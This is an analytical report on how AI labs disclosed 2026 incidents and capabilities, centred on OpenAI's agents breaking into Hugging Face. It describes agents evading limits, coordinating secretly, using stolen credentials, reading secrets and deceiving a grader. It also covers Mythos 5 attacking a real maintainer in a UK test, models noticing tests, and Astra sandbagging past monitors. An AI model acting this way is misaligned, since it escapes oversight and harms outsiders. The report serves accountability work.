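If a lab never plans to release a model, there is no release date from which to count the 30 days. Anthropic's Model 2 was in that position in August. A lab can still show such a model to officials, since CAISI has tested unreleased models, and the order lets developers ask about models under development. But neither arrangement requires a lab to tell officials about the model.

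Officials have sensible reasons to prefer testing a nearly finished model. Training can change a model's abilities considerably, so an early test may soon be out of date, as happened with ARC's tests of GPT-4. Testers also have limited time, and each additional copy of a model increases the risk of theft.

These are mostly reasons to delay handing over a model, and much weaker reasons to delay telling officials about a result. A lab could send CAISI a short confidential notice when a model does far better than expected, then provide the model once it is stable. The notice might be a false alarm, but officials would have time to prepare a test or ask other labs whether they had seen anything similar.

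President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their current and planned training and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but by May 2026 the White House was again discussing many of its ideas, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials who know that training has begun at least know which lab to ask about surprising capabilities, even if none have been reported. The June order contains no equivalent requirement, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier models.

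Labs sometimes report earlier than they have to. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics relevant to encryption months before the public heard of it. These disclosures depended on researchers recognising that the results were important and on executives being willing to share them.

### The British test of July 2026

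A government that runs its own tests can also be among the first to see a model misbehave. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

In this case, officials learned what the model had done from their own test, so they did not have to rely on the lab to report it. The maintainer, who was outside both the lab and the government and had not agreed to be part of the test, probably encountered the fake accounts before learning that an AI model was behind them.

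The institute and Anthropic each published an investigation in October, about three months after the test. The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

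Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may be smaller in real use. Both government testers and a lab's own testers would have difficulty telling whether it is, so early government access doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

The institute also depends on labs for access. In September, between the test and the two reports, Anthropic reportedly left it out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. A government can therefore know a great deal about one model and still have to wait for the public release of the next. The timing alone doesn't show that the July incident influenced Anthropic's decision.

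### Reported rejections of unreleased models

In December, Axios reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The column, which interstice (2026) reproduced on LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also said that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". Axios did not name the models, the companies or a source for this claim. In an introduction to the column, interstice attributes the rejections to the NSA, but the column attributes them to the administration as a whole.

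The claim is plausible, given that in June officials restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit another model. It is also vague. "Rejected" might mean that officials forbade a release, advised against it or refused to clear a list of customers. Some of the "pulled back" models could be the ones the public already knew about from June.

If officials did reject models that nobody outside the labs and the government had heard of, they must have learned enough about them to object. Early access would then have warned the government, but other labs, software makers and independent researchers may not have been warned. They would not have known whether a lab had abandoned a model because it was disappointing or because the government considered it too capable to release.

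## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, May to August 2026

A lab can warn a government or another company only about what its own managers know. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen models breaking their limits in late May, but six weeks later the leaders handling a related security incident did not know the full extent of the problem. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public about the attack before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

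OpenAI was running its models as thousands of "agents", separate copies that can use tools and work for long periods. It intended the agents to work alone and, on many tasks, without internet access. They got round both restrictions, left messages for one another in an internal system for distributing software, and used login details they found online to get into Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that only a few staff used and OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

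The break-in also revealed that agents could pool their work to achieve things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The staff who noticed the messages in May saw an early form of this capability.

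The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Not public |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board | On-call responders | Advised that the test could continue |
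| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the software system | Incident-response leaders; JFrog, the system's maker, learns of the flaw | Repaired the system and let testing resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Shut the agents out and told law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
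| 19 July | An alert reveals an attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies | OpenAI connected its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public | News organisations and other AI companies asked for details |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public learns of the May and June warnings | Critics asked what was still missing |

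### What staff saw in May and June

On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the software system asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet. At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

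OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom, if anyone, it told. The team may have kept the observation to itself, or it may have told a manager who thought it unimportant. A clearer rule would help if the team didn't know it should report the observation, but a manager who dismissed a report would need better judgement or stricter instructions.

A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. They also found that the agents were using the software system both as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

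OpenAI did not explain this advice either. One possible reason is that agents taking ExploitGym are supposed to behave like attackers, so responders could have mistaken a real escape for an energetic attempt at the task. But the responders had understood the main facts, and there is no sign that the people who led the next investigation learned of them.

### What the leaders knew on 6 July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software system. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the system offline, cancelled the agents' login details and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. That day OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

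According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had discovered the board nine days earlier. An outside company therefore learned of the software flaw before these leaders learned of the agents' behaviour.

The responders had a security problem and understandably dealt with it as one. Security teams have a well-established routine for a software flaw, which is to tell the maker and fix it. OpenAI later acknowledged that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour may take several specialist teams.

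*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. It lists deleting the agents' messages among the July repairs, which could mean that somebody on staff knew the messages were there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their removal a side effect of rebuilding the system. Both accounts could be right if some responders had seen the messages but the leaders had not.

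The missing information mattered because the repairs changed the software but not the models. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents running on that model found a new way to leave messages. Leaders who knew that agents had learned to cooperate would have had good reason to doubt that repairing the system was enough.

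### Hugging Face's warning

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July. It also contacted the cloud company Modal, because the agents were working from a system that a customer ran on Modal. Modal therefore heard about the attack a week before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

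Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and that it did not know which model powered them. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face could publish so soon because it did not wait to find out who was responsible.

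OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Accounts differ on when this happened. OpenAI's technical report dates the contact to 17 July, but Willison's chronology puts it on 16 July. On the website Security Affairs, Paganini (2026) summarised a July Reuters report that the companies did not discuss the breach until about 20 July. Reuters' sources may not have known about a routine customer enquiry, or may not have counted it as a discussion of the breach.

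Accounts also differ on when the intrusion began. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that it began on 11 July, which agrees with OpenAI's report. In its later technical timeline, Hugging Face traced the agents' actions back to 9 July but estimated that they spent only about two and a half days inside its systems. The agents were probably preparing elsewhere before then, since OpenAI's report also says that agents were working from the Modal customer's system on 9 July.

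### How OpenAI identified its own models

According to Reuters, OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after reading Hugging Face's notice. OpenAI reported that a monitoring alert on 19 July started its investigation, and that staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day. Both accounts can be true if staff were at first looking at logs of something else, but they give different impressions of how much OpenAI discovered on its own.

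In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had found the unusual activity internally, which was accurate but incomplete. The alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and by the company's later account those actions played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to realise what had happened.

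The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software system in its own investigation. Neither company had recognised from its own evidence that they were investigating the same incident.

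OpenAI told the public the next day, ten days after the break-in began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* gives the same interval, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

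The first statement was incomplete. It described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI corrected this, saying it had never intended to release the model. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. It has not said whether the committee knew about the May and June warnings before then.

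Reuters calculated that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery of its role. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the reporting but did not specify them. Its own August report later showed that the delay was nearly eight weeks, from the team's observation in late May to the discovery on 20 July.

In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts in May, on tasks that it considered unrelated to the July attack. Researchers who reviewed the activity later told Reuters that the agents had also probed the site for weaknesses, according to CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). If they are right, Hugging Face had a reason to want a warning almost two months before the break-in.

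### How clear the signs were at the time

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, it wrote "should have" instead, and conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings had contributed to the incident. The summary's wording is more candid because, by writing "should", OpenAI accepted that staff made a mistake and did not merely miss an opportunity.

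The appeal to hindsight has some merit. OpenAI runs many tests at once, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that this makes close monitoring difficult. Models from every leading lab sometimes cheat on tests, usually in harmless ways such as looking up an answer. The agents could write their first notes with login details that OpenAI had given them, so the notes did not look like a break-in. OpenAI also knew of no earlier case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Few people who saw a request for a missing file in May would have predicted an attack on another company in July.

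Staff could have seen that something was wrong without predicting the attack. In May agents were on the internet although OpenAI had forbidden it, and in June responders knew that agents were moving through the network. By 5 July agents had controlled an important internal system for more than a week. Each of these facts showed that OpenAI was failing to contain its agents. OpenAI's handling of the June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders had already learned about the message board that leaders still did not know about in July.

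The agents also made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they tried to deceive the automated program they thought would grade their work, and discussed this openly in their written reasoning. Investigators saw one transcript from before the July repairs, in which the agent noted that others had made a bulletin board. OpenAI already had software that could read such reasoning and raise an alarm, but was not running it on these tests.

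OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate also relies partly on hindsight, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. It is still fair to conclude that staff could have seen much more with existing tools than they did.

### The outside assessment

METR and Redwood Research published their assessment on the same day as OpenAI's report and reached no conclusion about escalation. OpenAI had asked them to look at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which began after the team's observation in late May. The alert of 27 June fell within that period, but the agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, and excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

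Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR did not record when the researchers had learned this, so their statements don't prove that they knew in May.

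The assessment corrected part of OpenAI's first explanation. In July, OpenAI said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the required answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. In its August summary, OpenAI agreed that most of the agents already had the answers. A similar outside review of the staff's decisions might also have corrected OpenAI's account of those decisions.

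METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR said the company had cut nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what the assessment noted. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future and that this had affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings. Still, an investigator who needs the lab's goodwill to be invited back is not well placed to criticise its managers.

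### What OpenAI changed

Besides the new monitoring system, with its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, OpenAI promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get past restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents. The rules will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a test, and who can approve restarting it. A team that saw what the May team saw would then have an instruction to follow, and an on-call responder would know whether they had the authority to let the test continue.

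OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in a test or in the type of training that contributed to the incident. It is also building a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers an alert. Better controls were clearly still needed after the discovery. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it then identified another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

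In response, OpenAI paused some training of models that it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. This was partly because its next model, Astra, raised separate concerns about cyberattacks.

When OpenAI announced the plan, it was still developing the escalation triggers and reviewing how staff had handled the early warnings. It said the rules would cover telling affected outsiders "where appropriate", but gave no deadline for telling them or its directors. The new rules may therefore do more to pass warnings up within the company than to alert outsiders who could be harmed.

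### What OpenAI left out

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted to know more about how the attack had happened. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the investigation was continuing. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it about a month later.

When OpenAI's report came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents. METR partly filled this gap by describing the instructions, which told the agents to use only one specified weakness for each task. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages. OpenAI did publish some messages and reasoning in its shorter summary.

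The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Delangue wanted the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would help outsiders check a lab's description of its models. They would reveal less about the staff, because an agent's log would not include conversations between engineers and managers.

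OpenAI has published far more about the agents' decisions than about its employees'. Nobody outside the company knows whom the May team told, who advised continuing the test in June, or what information the leaders had when testing resumed in July. State officials may find out, because Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Those actions do not settle whether any law had required OpenAI to report the incident.

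### The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic discovered its three incidents only after the news about OpenAI prompted it to look.

There is less evidence that OpenAI's disclosure led to Meta's. Meta may have run a similar search, or it may have already known and found it easier to speak once OpenAI had taken most of the criticism. Labs that admit to an incident second or third usually attract less attention, so the first disclosure is especially valuable to everyone else.

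The delays are hard to compare. OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in at Hugging Face ten days after the attack began and one day after recognising that role. Axios gave no dates for the events at Anthropic and Meta, so its account doesn't show how long either company took. OpenAI's one-day delay also came after Hugging Face had published its notice and asked law enforcement to investigate, when silence would have been risky.

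OpenAI was slower to disclose events that no outsider was already investigating. At Black Hat on 5 August, it described the agents' takeover of its software system, which responders had discovered a month earlier. The public learned on 26 August that a team had noticed the message board three months earlier.

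## OpenAI's notices on Astra and on an unreleased mathematics model

OpenAI moved much faster when its own tests suggested that Astra, its next major model, might be dangerous. On 7 August 2026, while still investigating the Hugging Face break-in, it announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Two months later it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had a written threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities but none for mathematics, so it had to decide for itself what to tell people about the mathematics model and when.

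### The notice of 7 August

A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them, all without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

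In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited expert assessments and internal tests from "the past few days", which showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in coding by agents. It published no scores and did not say which systems Astra had attacked, who had made the judgement or whether the board knew.

OpenAI gave the news to Axios before any other news outlet. The Axios story quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release, so the Trump administration knew by the time the story appeared. It isn't public whether the official or the reporter heard first. Officials may have had no way to check OpenAI's conclusion at that point, since OpenAI said it would arrange government testing.

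The official was right to say "voluntarily", because the framework did not require OpenAI to tell a government. The company had given early notice once before, in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology.

### Giving notice before proof

Suspecting that a model is Critical takes much less time than proving it. If a model breaks into one well-protected browser, testers have good reason to worry, but the definition refers to "many" systems and to flaws of all severities. The testers still have to try other targets, bring in experts and make sure that the model isn't repeating an attack from its training data. A lab that waits for all this may spend weeks using a dangerous model under ordinary precautions, whereas a lab that acts as soon as it can't rule out the danger will have stronger precautions in place while it finishes the tests.

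Giving notice at a lower probability produces more false alarms. Suppose a lab gives notice whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If its estimates are right, nine in ten of the models it puts at exactly 10% will not have crossed it. A lab that waits until it is 90% sure will seldom be wrong, but it will give no notice about a model at 60%, which is more likely than not to have crossed the threshold.

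A false alarm in August would have done OpenAI fairly little harm. Its first steps were to isolate test environments, encrypt the model's weights and monitor Astra whenever it worked as an agent, and the Hugging Face incident had already shown that the company needed better controls. A false alarm could have harmed outsiders more, since security teams might have rearranged their work for a threat that never came and then taken the next warning less seriously. "Cannot rule out" can also mean anything from a slim chance to near certainty, so even a rough probability would have helped readers.

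A low test score is also becoming weaker evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, describes adversarial tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this in its cyber tests. But if a model can hide an ability, a rule triggered only by a high score may take effect too late.

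### The rating and the limited release

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first notice. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser and, separately, turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control.

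This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the model meets the full definition of the threshold. The examples OpenAI published come from browser software and one operating system, while the threshold requires either success against many systems or a new strategy carried out from start to finish. The company may have had more evidence that it could not safely publish. It was still disclosing the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers when it mentioned them publicly.

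OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it judges its safeguards sufficient, and it released this one as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, and Sol refused 59%, which left other filters to catch the rest. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, customers could at first use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not to create attacks. A small group of testers got the stronger capabilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

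OpenAI accepted that the limits would also hinder some legitimate security work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Defenders outside the chosen group had nearly four weeks' notice that such a model existed, but did not get the abilities they had been warned about.

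### Whether Hugging Face or the share offering affected the timing

OpenAI was already slowing its research before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same order of events. The company imposed strict controls after the Hugging Face incident and added more once Astra looked as if it might be Critical.

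Most of the pauses can be separated by cause. Straight after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models on work that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these jobs one by one. For two weeks it also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The finding about Astra led OpenAI to stop any internal work with the model that did not meet the new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of these jobs were still on hold.

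The incident may also have made OpenAI more willing to disclose. Its staff had just missed several warnings and had reason to take the next one seriously, and the company had reason to show that it could disclose bad news promptly. Fortune (2026) connected the new launch strategy with the incident. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI described the two as separate, and nobody has shown that it would have kept quiet without the incident. Officials had also briefed labs on the new federal testing framework three days before the notice, which could have given OpenAI another reason to tell the White House.

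The evidence linking the notice to OpenAI's planned share offering is weaker. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described both companies as trying to persuade investors that they would grow and governments that they were careful. A warning about Astra could have helped OpenAI do both by presenting the product as powerful and the company as cautious. But investors also learned from it that the product might be late and that customers would not get all of it. Anthropic was closer to its own offering. No public document or insider account links the date of OpenAI's notice to the sale of shares, and the tests explain the date well enough.

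Rivalry more plausibly influenced how people received the later announcement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated the training pause, which OpenAI made public on 18 August, as a move in its contest with Anthropic. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

### When OpenAI saw the mathematical ability

On 1 August, six days before the cyber notice, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results by an internal version of Astra in fields including lattice cryptography. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices early that month to discuss what would be left for people to do. One of them, Daniel Litt, thought human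 expertise in mathematics might be lost altogether.

They could not have known about the model that produced the October manuscripts, because OpenAI had not begun training it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, the day OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for security reasons. The two were probably the same run, though OpenAI did not connect them in either post. By 1 September, staff had seen a "step change" in the model's performance.

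| Date in 2026 | Astra | The newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that it may be Critical | Training has not begun |
| 28 August | OpenAI is preparing the release | Training begins |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating | Staff have seen a step change and set it famous open problems |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases it | Agents are working on the problems |
| 8 September | Available to customers | OpenAI publishes the Navier–Stokes proof |
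| 21 September | Available to customers | OpenAI announces more than 100 solved problems |
| 6 October | Available to customers | OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts |

On the day OpenAI briefed reporters about Astra's rating, it was already training a more capable model. It mentioned the restarted run that day but not the new results. Staff had only a few days of evidence, and no OpenAI rule required them to publish it. But people who thought they were learning about the company's most advanced work were hearing about the previous model.

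### Who heard about the proof first

OpenAI tested the new model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, partly because staff had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of them. Its agents surprised the researchers by solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved more agents to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. On 5 September, after about 88 hours, roughly 10,000 agents proved that a fluid that starts smoothly can, under a smooth outside force, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Astra finished a computer-checked version of the proof 17 hours later.

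OpenAI then contacted two mathematicians it believed were the source of the rumour, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. An employee of OpenAI's closest rival was therefore among the first outsiders known to have heard, though Alpöge was working with Buckmaster in a personal capacity. OpenAI wanted to agree on credit and a joint announcement. The two men had solved a different version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had done so first. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of how its work began, and that OpenAI denies his.

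Reporters learned of the proof next, on a press call before OpenAI published it, and the public could read it on 8 September. American officials may have heard separately, since OpenAI briefed them on mathematics relevant to encryption months before that work became public.

OpenAI said it published to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. The rumour probably influenced the decision too. Competition usually gives labs a reason to keep quiet about an unreleased model, but here it gave OpenAI a reason to test the model on famous problems at once and publish before someone else could claim the same result.

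### Preparing the October release

The larger collection was harder to publish. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, OpenAI admitted that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and had led to internal discussions about how to inform the field. OpenAI had approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group, known as AGMAI, says its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any lab's decisions.

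By then mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved many problems, but it had given few details. Someone who had spent years on an open question could not easily find out whether a machine had already answered it. The advisers asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do and received more than 600 replies.

AGMAI opens *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The group feared that labs with private models would get ahead of everyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the group also wanted to know the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

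OpenAI followed part of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to keep improving the papers and to pay for workshops on them, and it gave an average computing cost. But it defended testing unreleased models as a way to build better tools for scientists. OpenAI also had a safety reason to continue testing, since a lab that stops giving its models hard problems will learn less about what they can do. It could have addressed more of the advisers' concern by testing on fewer problems and sharing access sooner.

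Outsiders learned much more about the ability from the release than from the Navier–Stokes proof. That proof took some 130 billion tokens of output, so a sceptic could have attributed it to enormous effort. In October, OpenAI disclosed that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The ability was therefore broad and needed fairly little compute. OpenAI's staff could see this weeks before anyone else.

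*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined what OpenAI had included and left out. The manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had tried, or 9%, compared with a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. About 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for advanced mathematics.

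### A written trigger compared with discretion

OpenAI's framework had no threshold for mathematical ability, so a model could not reach one through mathematics alone. The newer model may well have reached a threshold in another area. OpenAI called it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which was already rated Critical in cybersecurity, and said that its agents worked under strict safeguards. But in its posts of 8 September and 6 October, OpenAI gave no rating for the model and told the public almost nothing about its abilities in the areas the framework covered, despite disclosing a great deal about its mathematical ability.

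OpenAI made both disclosures quickly compared with GPT-4, which it had kept from the public for about seven months. It published the Astra notice a day after reaching its conclusion, and the Navier–Stokes post about a week after staff noticed the step change. In August, the written threshold required staff to answer a question, and an answer of yes or even perhaps had consequences for their own work. It also gave outsiders a definition against which to judge the later rating. With the mathematics, OpenAI could choose which results to show, and nobody could cite a rule requiring it to show the others.

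Leaving disclosure to the lab's discretion looks somewhat better in this comparison than it should, because the mathematics result was good news for OpenAI. A lab has more reason to publicise a famous proof than to announce an ability that alarms people, falls outside its thresholds and has attracted no rumours. A framework could cover such cases by requiring a notice for any result far above the lab's own forecast, whatever the subject. The lab would have to write down its forecasts beforehand and show them to someone outside the research team.

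## The cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026

Models that solve famous open problems may also be able to break codes. In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, but officials did not warn the public until 2 December and did not say then which systems were weak.

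Secure websites, messages and payments depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret even if they have never communicated before. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. To break RSA, one of the two main older types, an attacker has to find the prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The other type, elliptic-curve cryptography, uses a problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, although nobody is known to have built one. NIST therefore published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems in 2024, and organisations have been moving to them slowly.

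### What the labs disclosed and withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at the two labs had found the weaknesses separately (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A mathematical flaw affects every program that uses the algorithm, however well the program is written, so the usual fix is to switch to a different algorithm rather than patch individual programs.

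The labs said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or say whether both labs had found the same flaws. They said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

They withheld the methods for an obvious reason, since attackers could use them. The withheld dates would be of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them to check the labs' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Exact dates might show rivals how fast a lab's models are improving. They would also show how long the government and the labs waited before warning anyone else.

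Outsiders can still roughly estimate the timing for Anthropic. On 28 July the company described two much less serious attacks as the strongest it had found so far, so it probably found the new weaknesses after that. By October its cryptography research was in a "holding pattern" at the NSA's request, according to one of the unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News. If the weaknesses prompted that request, the government knew about them one to four months before the public did.

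Officials had known about the models' growing ability for longer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a column for Axios, dates the private conversations between the labs and the administration to the summer. According to the text that interstice copied, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The computing power might have been for running an attack they already had, or for having the models look for a better one. The summer reports may therefore have been about a surprising capability, and the specific flaws may have come later.

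| Date in 2026 | Event | Who newly knew |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Labs report fast progress in mathematics relevant to encryption | The NSA and CAISI |
| By October or November | The NSA reportedly asks labs to pause this research | Research staff at the labs |
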